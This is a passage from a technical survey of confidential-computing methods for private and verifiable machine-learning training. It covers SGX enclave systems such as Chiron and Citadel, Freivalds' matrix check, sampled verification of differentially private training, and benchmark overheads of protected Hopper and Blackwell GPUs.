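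On a shared machine, one tenant's enclave can therefore slow another tenant's work. Ma and colleagues built a load balancer that stops sending requests to a machine after five consecutive one-second readings of heavy swapping. With a demanding workload running alongside, the slowest 1% of MobileNetV1 requests took at least 815 milliseconds when the system rotated among machines, and at least 36 milliseconds with the new balancer. A training run that keeps its state in one enclave can't be redirected this way, so its operator would have to reserve the machine or its EPC.

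### Splitting a training run among enclaves

A system can work around a small EPC by splitting the data among several enclaves. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) does this for machine learning as a service, where a cloud company trains a model on a customer's data. The customer wants to hide the data, and the company wants to hide how it designs the model. Chiron runs the company's secret code in a sandbox inside an enclave, so the code can read the data but can't send them anywhere. Public code does the training, and a separate enclave, the parameter server, combines the updates.

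Chiron's timings are partly estimates, because it needed SGX features that no processor then on sale supported. Hunt and colleagues used a modified Linux kernel to count every event that would have forced an exit from an enclave. They then added 3.9 microseconds for each deliberate exit and 3.14 for each involuntary one, based on measurements from a laptop. The 3.14 microseconds, about 7,200 cycles at the laptop's 2.3 GHz, covers leaving and re-entering the enclave, but an EPC swap takes several times longer. They also list no penalty for slower access to encrypted memory, so real hardware would probably have been slower.

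The main test trained a nine-layer network with 2.3 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. With two enclaves, training took an estimated 10.07 hours instead of 9.70, a slowdown of roughly 4%. With eight, it took 3.79 hours instead of 3.14, a slowdown of roughly 20%.

A larger test, with AlexNet and a 200-category subset of the ImageNet photo collection, has contradictory results. The paper's text reports a 16% slowdown, but its results table shows Chiron finishing slightly sooner than the baseline, in 38.85 hours instead of 39.83. The table's baseline is probably wrong, because the paper's cost estimate supports the text. Computing costs rise from $36.19 to $43.12, which implies 19% more machine time, or a 16% drop in speed.

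The hours also don't reflect a loss of accuracy. The company's hidden code could leak data by varying when it exchanges parameters with the server, so Chiron makes the exchanges at a fixed rate, which often leaves the enclaves working with stale parameters. With eight enclaves on one machine, accuracy fell from 88.3% with unrestricted exchanges to 81.1% at the slowest fixed rate. Exchanging parameters three times as often raised it to 86.7%.

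Citadel drops Chiron's assumption that the company has no interest in stealing the data. It puts the code that handles data and the code that handles the model in different enclaves. The training enclaves compute gradients with code that the data owners can read. An aggregator enclave updates the model with code that only the model's owner has seen. Since gradients can reveal training data, Citadel hides each one by adding a random mask, chosen so that all the masks sum to zero. If three hospitals have gradients of 5, 2 and −1 and receive the masks 7, −3 and −4, they send 12, −1 and −5. The aggregator gets the correct total of 6 without learning any hospital's gradient.

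Zhang and colleagues ran this on real SGX hardware, with up to 32 training enclaves in Azure and 112 MB of EPC on each machine. Training a spam filter with 9,600 parameters took about 1.2 times as long as running the same code outside SGX, however many enclaves they used. For a version of AlexNet with 15.9 million parameters, the ratio rose from 1.09 with four enclaves to 1.73 with 32. Each update to that model fills about 64 MB at four bytes per number, so two updates exceed the aggregator's EPC. Having the training enclaves add up their updates in a tree, instead of sending them all to the aggregator, lowered the ratio from 1.73 to 1.65.

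These ratios understate Citadel's overhead because the baseline already includes its masking, encryption and network traffic. Using 32 enclaves instead of one raised throughput by a factor of 4.7 to 19.6, depending on the model.

| System | Workload | Hardware | Baseline | Time relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron (Hunt and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 2.3 million parameters, 2–8 enclaves | Ordinary Xeon and Core i7 machines with a performance model for SGX | Ordinary Theano | 1.04–1.2 (estimated) |
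| Chiron | AlexNet on 225,000 ImageNet photos, 16 enclaves | Same | Ordinary Theano | About 1.19 from costs, 0.98 from the table |
| Single enclave (Zhang and colleagues) | AlexNet on 32-by-32 images | Azure, 168 MB EPC | Ordinary TensorFlow | 2.9 to about 17 |
| Citadel | Classifiers for eye scans, text messages and handwritten digits | Azure, up to 32 training enclaves, 112 MB EPC each | Same code outside SGX | 1.09–1.73 |
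| S3ML (Ma and colleagues) | Image classification, inference only | Xeon E3-1240 v6, 93 MB usable EPC | Ordinary Linux | 1.09–3.77 |

None of these systems computes a proof of training. Chiron and Citadel also keep the training recipe secret from the data owners, and that recipe includes the optimizer and learning rates that a public manifest would declare. A proof could use a commitment that hides the recipe, but an auditor would then know only that the trainer followed some fixed procedure.

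### Checking a GPU's matrix products

All of these systems train on CPUs, which are too slow for large models. Some newer GPUs have built-in protection. With an older GPU, the enclave can offload the heavy arithmetic to the GPU and check the results.

For matrix multiplication, there is a way to check an answer with far less work than computing it. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in the 1970s. Suppose an enclave sends a GPU two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$, and the GPU returns a matrix $C$ that should equal $AB$. Recomputing the product by the usual method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. The enclave instead picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

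$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

If $C = AB$, this holds for every $r$. The left side is two matrix-vector products and the right side is one. Each product takes $n^2$ multiplications, so the check takes $3n^2$. For $n = 4{,}096$, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

If $C$ is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has some nonzero entry $D_{ij}$. The check can pass only if row $i$ of $Dr$ is zero, which means

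$$D_{ij}\, r_j + \sum_{l \neq j} D_{il}\, r_l = 0.$$

Whatever the other entries of $r$ are, at most one value of $r_j$ satisfies this equation. If the enclave draws each entry at random from $s$ possible numbers, a wrong answer passes with probability at most $1/s$. If the entries are only 0 or 1, this bound is one half, and 20 independent repetitions bring it below one in a million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near eight million, the bound for a single check with random entries is about one in eight million.

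A tiny example shows the mechanics. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the GPU returns 51 in place of 50. With $r = (2, 3)$, the enclave computes $Br = (28, 38)$ and $A(Br) = (104, 236)$, but $Cr = (104, 239)$. The last entries differ, so it rejects the answer. The GPU must not know $r$ before it commits to $C$, or it could choose an error that $r$ cancels.

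### Slalom's blinding and why training breaks it

Tramèr and Boneh used Freivalds' check in *Slalom* (2019), a system for inference. The enclave sends each layer's matrix multiplication to the GPU, checks the result, and computes the simple nonlinear functions between layers itself. The check needs exact equality, so Slalom converts the numbers to integers modulo a prime.

The check protects integrity only, since the GPU still receives the layer's input $x$. To hide $x$, Slalom blinds it. Before any request arrives, the enclave picks a random vector $u$ and computes $Wu$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. When the request comes, it sends the GPU $x + u$, which looks completely random, and subtracts the stored value from the answer:

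$$W(x + u) - Wu = Wx.$$

The enclave must use each $u$ for only one input. If it reused a $u$, the GPU could subtract one of the two blinded messages from the other and learn the difference between the inputs.

Computing $Wu$ takes as much work as computing $Wx$, so blinding saves time only if the enclave can compute $Wu$ in advance, which requires having $W$ in advance. In training, $W$ changes at every step, and the new weights aren't available until the previous step is over. The enclave would have to compute each $Wu$ while the GPU waited, and it might as well compute $Wx$ directly. Blinding also has trouble with products of two secrets, which arise in the backward pass because the gradient of a weight matrix is a product of activations and error signals.

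LoRA fine-tuning is a partial exception, because the large matrices stay frozen and their blinding values stay valid. The enclave would still need a fresh $Wu$ for every token at every layer. A prediction service could compute these values overnight, but a training run has no idle time in which to do so.

Freivalds' check itself carries over to training, since it does not require $W$ to stay the same. Its drawback is data transfer, because the enclave must receive the inputs and outputs of every matrix product. For one layer with 4,096 outputs and a batch of 8,192 tokens, the output alone is 134 MB at four bytes per number.

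### Random checks on differentially private training

A design from September 2026, *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, avoids that traffic by checking whole training steps and recomputing only a random sample of them. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* credits two earlier systems, TrustFL and GINN, with the idea of sampled checks on a GPU. In the differentially private training that it covers, the trainer shortens every example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $L$ at each step, then adds up the results with random noise $z$:

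$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{L}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} \bar g_i + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 L^2 I),$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company that has promised privacy has a reason to leave some of it out.

The trusted core, a confidential virtual machine, keeps the official weights and optimizer state and draws the seeds for the batches and the noise. The GPU uses the batch seed to determine the batch, computes and clips the gradients, and sends their average to the core. The core first checks that the norm of this average is at most $L$, which takes little enough compute to do at every step. It then decides secretly and at random whether to recompute the step from the same batch. Finally, it releases the noise seed, and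 the core and the GPU apply the same update.

The GPU commits to its answer before the core flips the coin, so it can't limit wrong answers to unchecked steps. It also commits before it has access to the noise, so it can't choose a gradient that cancels the noise. Checks go into a queue so that training doesn't wait for them, but the core issues its certificate only after all of them have passed.

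Even an honest GPU's floating-point results differ slightly from a CPU's, so the core has to accept small differences. As in a training proof, a dishonest trainer could exploit a fixed tolerance at every step. The core therefore keeps a running total of the differences on checked steps and aborts the run when the total passes a limit. When a difference is unusually large, the core recomputes the step in 64-bit arithmetic, and it limits how many such cases it accepts. For the GPT-2 models, these rules limit the tolerated push over a whole run to 9.5 times $L$, about as much as nine or ten completely forged steps. The chance that a run exceeds this limit and still passes is at most 5%.

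### What the checks cost

The test machine had one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU and an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with 64 CPUs and 512 GB of memory. The baseline was the same private training on the same GPU without checks. The language models were trained with LoRA. Each time in the table is for one epoch.

| Model and task | GPU alone | Added time, checking 10% of steps | Added time, checking 15% | Everything in the CPU TEE (estimate) |
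|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, descriptions from structured facts (WebNLG) | 109 s | 5.6% | 11.8% | 9.2 times as long |
| GPT-2 Medium, descriptions from structured facts (E2E) | 302 s | 4.4% | 14.2% | 8.4 times |
| RoBERTa Base, logical relation of two sentences (MNLI) | 632 s | 14.9% | 26.3% | 8.0 times |
| RoBERTa Large, same task | 1,873 s | 13.5% | 30.2% | 8.5 times |

Across all eight combinations of language model and task, checking 10% of the steps added between 4.4% and 14.9%.

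The last column is extrapolated from five training steps. It also compares a CPU inside a TEE with a GPU outside one, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between CPUs and GPUs and shouldn't be counted as SEV-SNP overhead. EPC overflow doesn't explain the gap either, because a confidential virtual machine with 512 GB of memory doesn't have a small EPC.

Overhead jumps when the share of steps checked rises from 10% to 15% because the CPUs can no longer finish checking while the GPU trains. For RoBERTa Large on a question-matching task (QQP), one epoch has 1,421 steps and takes 1,724 seconds on the GPU alone. Recomputing a step takes roughly 560 core-seconds, or 10 seconds on 56 cores. Checking 10% of the steps (142) on 64 cores therefore takes about 1,240 seconds, which is less than the training time. Checking 15% (213) takes about 1,860 seconds, so the GPU has to wait. The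 measured epoch times were 1,911 and 2,176 seconds. A bigger CPU machine would restore the low overhead, but the overhead percentage doesn't include its price.

### The chance of catching a cheat

If the core checks each step independently with probability $q$, a bad step escapes with probability $1 - q$, and $k$ bad steps all escape with probability $(1-q)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

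$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

At a checking rate of 10%, a trainer who forges 50 steps gets caught with probability $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. The probability falls to 65% for 10 forged steps and 10% for one. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* gets its 99.5% detection rate from this formula rather than from a count of caught attacks. The formula applies only to forgeries too large for the tolerance rules to accept.

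The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so fifty forged steps are as easy to catch among 14,000 as among 500, as long as the core checks the same share of steps. Keeping that share in a longer run requires more checks.

For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, checks were so slow that the core made fewer of them. Checking 2% of the steps added 13% to the training time. At that rate, the core catches a run with 50 forged steps only 64% of the time, so a 13% overhead provides much less protection than it does for the language models.

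Whether it is safe to miss a few forged steps depends on what the trainer wants. A trainer who only wants a better model has little to gain from them. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* tested three attacks that steer the model towards one trained without noise. Fifty forged steps improved the results by less than one point on all but one task, where the gain was about 2.3 points. Tests of whether an outsider could tell who was in the training data found no extra leakage.

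A trainer who wants to leak someone's record is another matter. The paper also proves a worst-case result, in which $k$ forged steps out of $T$, on a dataset of $N$ records, multiply the privacy loss $\varepsilon$ (smaller is more private) by about

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{k}{T}\,(4N^2 - 1)}.$$

For the question-matching task, with 363,846 records and 14,210 steps over ten epochs, a single forged step multiplies $\varepsilon$ by about 6,100. This raises it from the promised 2 to roughly 12,000, which leaves the person the forged step targets with no meaningful privacy guarantee. The paper acknowledges this case and argues that a trainer who cares about accuracy has no reason to try it. That argument is reasonable for a company tempted to add too little noise, but an auditor worried about deliberate leaks would need a check on every step.

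### What the GPU still reads

The GPU holds the entire dataset unencrypted, along with the activations, every example's gradient, and a synchronized copy of the weights and optimizer state. After each step it also receives the seed for the noise, because sending a short seed is much faster than sending back an updated model. The core prevents the trainer from choosing the noise or reacting to it in advance, but the trainer can subtract it afterwards.

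This is acceptable when the trainer already has the data and only needs to convince a regulator that the released model is private. It would be useless to a hospital that rents the GPU from a company it doesn't trust. The certificate also depends entirely on the attested core, because there is no separate proof to check if someone forges an attestation.

### Proving inside SGX

*TEEvil* (Puddu, Lain and colleagues, 2019) is an early prototype that runs a prover in an enclave, though for payments rather than training. It is a service through which people could rent out their social-media accounts or sell their votes, built as a warning that TEEs make such a market possible. The enclave holds the account passwords and pays the owners in ZCash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the parties and amount of a payment. A hidden payment requires a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that the payment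 is valid. Computing that proof inside the enclave keeps the payment details from whoever runs the machine.

The overhead attributed to that prototype is about 10%, for one small zk-SNARK. This figure is provisional and is weak evidence of the overhead for larger proofs. A payment proof has a small witness, and if the prover's working data fit in the EPC, the prover spends most of its time on arithmetic and rarely has to leave the enclave.

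Proving could be much slower when the training witness doesn't fit in the EPC, because of how provers use memory. Many proof systems rely on the number-theoretic transform, a Fourier transform for integers modulo a prime. In its simplest form, a transform of $2^{25}$ numbers makes 25 passes over the data, and many of those passes combine numbers that are far apart in memory. At 32 bytes each, the numbers fill 1 GiB, or 262,144 pages. On an old chip with 93 MB of usable EPC, each pass would have to swap in every page. At 64,000 cycles per page and 3 GHz, swapping would take 5.6 seconds per pass and 140 seconds in all. The arithmetic takes only about 21 seconds, assuming 150 cycles for each of the 16.8 million multiplications in a pass, so swapping would make the transform nearly eight times slower.

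Better software could avoid most of this swapping. A prover can load one group of pages, do about half of the passes on it while it is in the EPC, and then move on to the next. The transform then needs only two sweeps through memory, and swapping adds about 11 seconds instead of 140. The slowdown falls to a factor of around 1.5, so an enclave's proving overhead depends on how the programmer organized the transform as well as on the chip.

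On a recent Xeon, the 24 GB prover in Verifiable Fine-Tuning would fit in the EPC, so its slowdown would depend mainly on how quickly the processor reads and writes encrypted memory.

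## Paired tests on confidential virtual machines and GPUs

On current server processors, protected memory is large enough that page swapping no longer causes most of the overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports an overhead of about 4–5% in SGX and 5–10% in a TDX confidential virtual machine for running a whole language model on CPUs. Large-scale training needs GPUs, though. In Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, arithmetic inside the GPU runs at close to full speed, and the delay comes from encrypted traffic on the links around it.

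### Three encrypted links

The first link is PCIe, which connects the CPU to the GPU. Data crossing it in either direction are encrypted and pass through the staging buffer, or bounce buffer, in ordinary memory. On the CPU side, each GPU's secure session runs on a single core, so adding threads doesn't speed up the copying.

The second is the command channel, which the CPU uses to submit kernels to the GPU. A kernel is a small program that does one job, such as a matrix multiplication. With protection on, each submission goes through an encrypted channel to a control processor on the GPU. A training step can involve thousands of submissions.

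The third is NVLink, which carries data between GPUs. NVIDIA's (2025) August release notes describe a mode that assigns eight Hopper GPUs to one confidential virtual machine but leaves their NVLink traffic unencrypted. At that time, Blackwell's protected mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that, with a newer driver, eight B200s worked together. Protected multi-GPU training on Blackwell is therefore recent, and few measurements of it exist.

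### Eight B200s, with protection on and off

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s, keeping the disks, software and GPUs the same. One run used a TDX virtual machine with GPU protection on, and the other used an ordinary virtual machine with GPU protection off. The difference between the runs is therefore the combined overhead of TDX and GPU protection.

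They restarted the server between runs because earlier programs can leave a protected GPU in a bad state. One early test without a clean restart showed a 16% slowdown on a workload whose real slowdown was 2%. Protection also disables Nvidia's kernel profiler and usual timers because they could leak information through timing, so the throughput results rely on other clocks.

Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits if the overhead looks small. The study measures only performance and assumes that the protection works, although attackers have broken attestation on some hardware.

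The training results cover two in-house models:

| Training run on eight B200s | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers (bf16) | 13.95 s per step | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid summarize this as a training overhead of "10 to 13%", which leaves out the FP8 run. They report that run in the body of the paper and recommend bf16 for protected training. The training table gives one time per configuration, without repeats or error ranges.

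### Does NVLink encryption explain the training overhead?

Asad and Grunseid attribute the training overhead entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. In the dense runs, each weight matrix is split among all eight GPUs, so the GPUs have to add up their partial results at every layer, an operation called an all-reduce. In the mixture-of-experts run, different GPUs hold different parts of the model and exchange data in an all-to-all operation.

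The paper's own measurements make the explanation hard to accept in full. On four B200s, protection lowered all-reduce bandwidth from 185 to 156 GB/s, a loss of 16%. The loss for all-to-all was 13%. The paper lists both losses as 10%.

A 16% loss of bandwidth means that the same all-reduce takes 19% longer. If a fraction $f$ of the unprotected step is communication that does not overlap with computation, the step should slow down by $0.19f$. A 13% slowdown then requires $f$ to be about 70%, which is high for a large dense model. With a 10% loss of bandwidth, $f$ would have to exceed 100%. Lost bandwidth alone cannot explain the FP8 run's 24% slowdown, because even a step consisting entirely of all-reduces would slow down by only 19%.

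Even without protection, the FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step. This contradicts the paper's explanation for the FP8 slowdown, which is that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. Protection also added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step, compared with 1.85 seconds for bf16. FP8 training probably needs extra kernels and small exchanges between GPUs to keep its numbers in range, and both slow down sharply under protection. Protection raised the latency of small writes between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The eight-GPU training runs may also have lost more bandwidth than the four-GPU test. The measured overall slowdowns are credible, but the study doesn't establish how much of them comes from NVLink.

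NVLink encryption can slow training far more without dedicated hardware. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied training in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and the GPUs average their gradients. No public driver supported encrypted traffic between GPUs at the time, so they wrote their own encryption kernels to run on the GPUs. With four GPUs, a training iteration took 8.68 times as long on average across their benchmarks, and about 42 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2.

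The ring-shaped all-reduce in the test has $2(n-1)$ stages for $n$ GPUs, and at each stage a GPU encrypts one piece of the gradient and decrypts another. Each GPU therefore performs $4(n-1)$ cryptographic operations per all-reduce. GPT-2 XL used 142 all-reduces per iteration, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 1,704 operations per iteration. Sending gradients in larger pieces reduced the slowdown from 42 times to about three times. Larger pieces normally make training slower, because the GPUs can't start exchanging gradients as early.

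These figures are a poor guide to Blackwell, which, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread, encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware at near line speed. The GPT-2 tests also used a batch of one example per GPU, so there was little computation relative to the gradient exchange. Lee and colleagues checked their encryption kernels against a real protected H100, but used only one GPU, so no gradients crossed NVLink.

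### The same GPU, from under 1% to 39%

In inference, the slowdown depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on one B200 with a standard version of the serving framework SGLang, and protection reduced throughput by 34–39%. Without protection, SGLang copies each new token to the CPU in the background and prepares the next step while the GPU is still working. With protection, the copy blocks the program, and the GPU sits idle until the copy finishes. At the highest load, the GPU was busy 57% of the time with protection and 74% without it. The extra idle time also reduced its power use.

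Moving the copy to a separate worker thread restores most of the overlap. In one test on a single GPU, this and related patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. With the patches, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% across a range of loads, and 6.5% in the worst of ten combinations of prompt and answer length. The 39% and the 1% come from different models. A larger model spends more time computing at each step, so the patches may not account for the whole difference.

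Some configurations lost more than 39%. When another framework, vLLM, submitted every kernel separately, its throughput fell from 246 to 127 tokens per second, a loss of 48%. A 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model lost only about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, but it lost 14% when the answers were short, because the GPUs then spent more time exchanging data about the prompts.

A training loop can lose the same overlap if it copies data to the CPU at every step. Many loops already do this to log the loss, which is a single number, but a trainer who needs a witness would have to copy gigabytes.

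### Testing the 12-microsecond cost model

To explain the inference results, Asad and Grunseid measured the time to submit one kernel. It took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, so they propose the model

$$\text{added time per step} = \text{submissions per step} \times 12\ \mu\text{s}.$$

They tested it with a synthetic program that imitates one step of text generation. The program has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus one for the output, for a total of 181. In eager mode, the CPU submits each multiplication separately. In graph mode, it records the whole sequence beforehand and submits it once. The last column below uses the unrounded difference of 12.25 microseconds.

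| Mode | Protection off | Protection on | Added time | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs | 2,217 µs |
| Graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs | 12 µs |

The model gets the direction right, since combining the submissions removes nearly all of the overhead, but it accounts for only 60% of the time that the eager run lost. Overlap can't explain the gap, because it would make the loss smaller than predicted. Even if the GPU did no work during submissions, the step would take 2,500 microseconds of GPU work plus $181 \times 15.7 \approx 2{,}842$ microseconds of submissions. That total of 5,342 microseconds is about 1,000 short of the measured time. Each submission in the eager run must have added more than 12 microseconds, about 20 on average.

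Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds per submission a minimum, and measured about 31 when all eight GPUs were in one protected group. They report that the model predicted vLLM's slowdown "to the submission". Protection added 2.28 milliseconds per step, which corresponds to about 185 submissions, and they say vLLM makes about that many. They don't explain how they counted the submissions. If they calculated the number from the slowdown, the match isn't evidence that the model is accurate.

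A range of 12 to 31 microseconds per submission is more sensible than a single figure for planning a training run. A fine-tuning step with 10,000 submissions would lose between 0.12 and 0.31 seconds if the GPU waited for each one. Large batches avoid most of this delay because each kernel runs long enough for the CPU to submit the next ones, but with small batches the GPU has to wait.

### The H100 and H200 results on a common scale

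Two other 2026 studies tested inference on a single Hopper GPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented an H100 from Google Cloud and reported throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They divide the difference by the protected throughput, whereas the Blackwell study divides by the unprotected throughput. By the Blackwell study's method, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

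Wang and colleagues also report that the first token took 22–28% longer to arrive. If the units in the paper are right, requests in that test waited several minutes on average, so the server was badly overloaded. The delay mostly reflects the length of the queue and is a poor measure of how long protection delays a single request. Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine loads at start-up, was switched off, and Wang and colleagues caution that they didn't test a complete security configuration.

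Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on an H200. They report a throughput overhead of 62.8% with one request at a time and 35.0% with batches of 64. A caption suggests that these are percentages of the unprotected throughput, but their latency results don't fit that reading. A 35.0% fall in throughput would have raised the time between tokens by about 54%, whereas they measured a rise of 35.2%. They probably divided by the protected throughput, which would make the actual losses about 39% and 26%.

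Older H100 results are lower. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), a study from Phala, found an average loss below 7%.

| Test | GPU and software | Throughput lost, relative to unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* | H100, vLLM from 2024 | Under 7% on average |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | About 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 in Google Cloud | 15.0% and 17.5% |
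| Schambach and colleagues | H200, TensorRT-LLM | Probably 26–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, patched SGLang, larger model | Under 1% across loads |

The results in this table come from different models, batch sizes and frameworks, so they don't establish that protection gets slower with each generation of GPU. Newer frameworks overlap more copying with computation, so they slow down more when protection prevents the overlap. A fixed delay also takes up a larger share of each training step on a faster GPU, because the step is shorter.

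Attestation adds little time to a long training run, even if the trainer repeats it every hour. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds to attest the virtual machine and GPU together, although they skipped some checks because their processor was a pre-production model.

### Exporting a 10 GB witness

Ordinary training sends little from the GPU to the CPU. But if the prover runs on another machine, the trainer has to export each step's witness. None of the paired studies measured this export, so the following estimates are inferences from the copying speeds they reported.

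Asad and Grunseid report two very different speeds for protected copies and don't explain the discrepancy. In their transfer tests, copies ran at about 10 GB/s in both directions, with 10.7 GB/s from GPU to CPU on a single thread. Elsewhere they report 3.5 GB/s from CPU to GPU, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. They give no unprotected speed from GPU to CPU, the direction a witness would travel, so the first row is based on the assumption that it matches the speed from CPU to GPU.

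| Copying speed | Time for 10 GB |
|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s, unprotected | 0.19 s |
| 10.7 GB/s, protected | 0.93 s |
| 3.5 GB/s, protected (slower figure) | 2.9 s |

Protection therefore makes the export 5 to 15 times slower. Whether that matters depends on how long the training step takes and how large the witness is.

In a seven-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a batch of 8,192 tokens, one set of activations for one layer takes 134 MB at four bytes per number. If the prover needs ten such sets per layer, a plausible number for this kind of model, the witness is about 43 GB. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one step takes $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. At the 550 trillion operations per second that the protected bf16 run achieved, presumably per GPU, the step takes about 0.6 seconds. Exporting the witness would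 take 4 seconds at 10.7 GB/s and 12 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Without protection, the export would take 0.8 seconds, which is still longer than the training step.

A worker thread can copy one step's witness while the GPU computes the next, but this saves little time if copying takes six times as long as training. Adding CPU threads didn't speed up copying from GPU to CPU, which ran at 9.8 GB/s with 16 threads, slightly slower than with one. Copying from eight GPUs at once should be faster in total, because each has its own encrypted session.

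The witness then has to leave the virtual machine. *CVM-Store* (2026) describes how a confidential virtual machine exchanges data with disks and network cards through another bounce buffer, because those devices can't access its private memory. The CPU would decrypt each gigabyte as it arrives from the GPU, encrypt it again for the prover, and copy it to the second buffer. Phala's *Performance Report* mentions a 200% increase in data-migration overhead when a proof system for web connections ran in a protected GPU. This also suggests that protection slows data movement, but the summary gives neither the method nor the baseline.

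If each step is proved before the next one starts, the export would add little to the total time, because the proof takes much longer. Verifiable Fine-Tuning needs about 17 seconds per step. The export becomes a problem when a trainer uses many provers in parallel to keep up with the GPU, or saves the witness to prove it later. The trainer could also export only the batch, the random seeds and occasional checkpoints, and let the prover recompute everything else. That works if both machines get identical results, as they would with exact fixed-point arithmetic.

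### Proving on the GPU that trained the model

Another way to avoid the export is to compute the proof on the GPU that holds the witness. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, and protection reserves only 0.7 GB of the chip's memory for the driver. A 24 GB prover like the one in Verifiable Fine-Tuning would fit beside many models. If its data had to come from the CPU, copying all 24 GB at 10 GB/s would take 2.4 seconds, or 14% of a 17-second proof. Kernel submissions should matter less, since 10,000 of them would add 0.12 to 0.31 seconds. However, the GPU can't train at full speed while it is proving.

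These estimates suggest a modest overhead, but little experimental evidence is available to check them. The main result comes from Zhou's *Performance Benchmark* (2025), which reports an overhead below 20% for SP1 on a confidential H200. Succinct funded the test, and Zhou's employer, Phala, also has an interest in the result because it rents out such GPUs.

The baseline is a bigger problem than the funding. Zhou compared the protected H200 with existing results from an AWS machine that has an Nvidia L4. By Zhou's figures, the H200 has about seven times the L4's computing power and 16 times its memory bandwidth. If the protected H200 took up to 20% longer than an unprotected L4, protection could have made it several times slower. The CPU may also have been the bottleneck on both machines, in which case the GPU made little difference. A comparison between two different GPUs can't distinguish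 between these explanations.

The comparison gives a rough idea of price. At Zhou's hourly rates of \$2.50 for the H200 and \$0.805 for the other machine, a proof that takes 20% longer on the H200 costs about 3.7 times as much. Measuring the overhead of protection would require running SP1 on the same H200 with protection on and off.

### Training on more than one machine

Large models train on many servers at once. GPUDirect RDMA normally lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid confirm that it is blocked in that mode on their B200 server. Data sent between GPUs on different servers must therefore pass through the CPU on each server. Confidential computing also rules out pinned memory, a fixed region of CPU memory that makes such transfers faster.

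None of these studies measured protected training across several servers, but the copying speeds again allow an estimate. Suppose two servers with eight GPUs each train the 41-billion-parameter model and average their gradients after every step. At two bytes per number, the gradients fill 82 GB, or about 10 GB for each GPU in a server. In a two-server all-reduce, each GPU sends about 10 GB and receives another 10 GB. If one CPU core per GPU handles both directions at a combined speed of about 10 GB/s, the copies take 2 seconds, which would add 13% to the 15.8-second step if they did not overlap with other work. At 3.5 GB/s, they would take 6 seconds and add 37%. The CPUs would also need time to encrypt the network traffic.

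LoRA fine-tuning largely avoids this. At rank 8, adapting four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers requires training 8.4 million parameters. Their gradients take up 34 MB at four bytes each, which the protected link can carry in about 3 milliseconds. Blocked RDMA is therefore a serious obstacle to training a large model from scratch but a minor one for the runs that Verifiable Fine-Tuning covers. The activations in the witness don't shrink as the gradients do, so exporting them between servers would still be slow.

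Each encrypted transfer needs a number that the GPU never reuses with the same key, and a long run can use up the available numbers. NVIDIA warns that in the mode for eight Hopper GPUs, the application will crash if they run out. This mode can't change keys while running, so the operator has to restart the virtual machine. Frequent witness exports would use up the numbers faster. Each restart from a saved checkpoint also gives a dishonest operator a chance to attempt a rollback.

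### What TDISP would change

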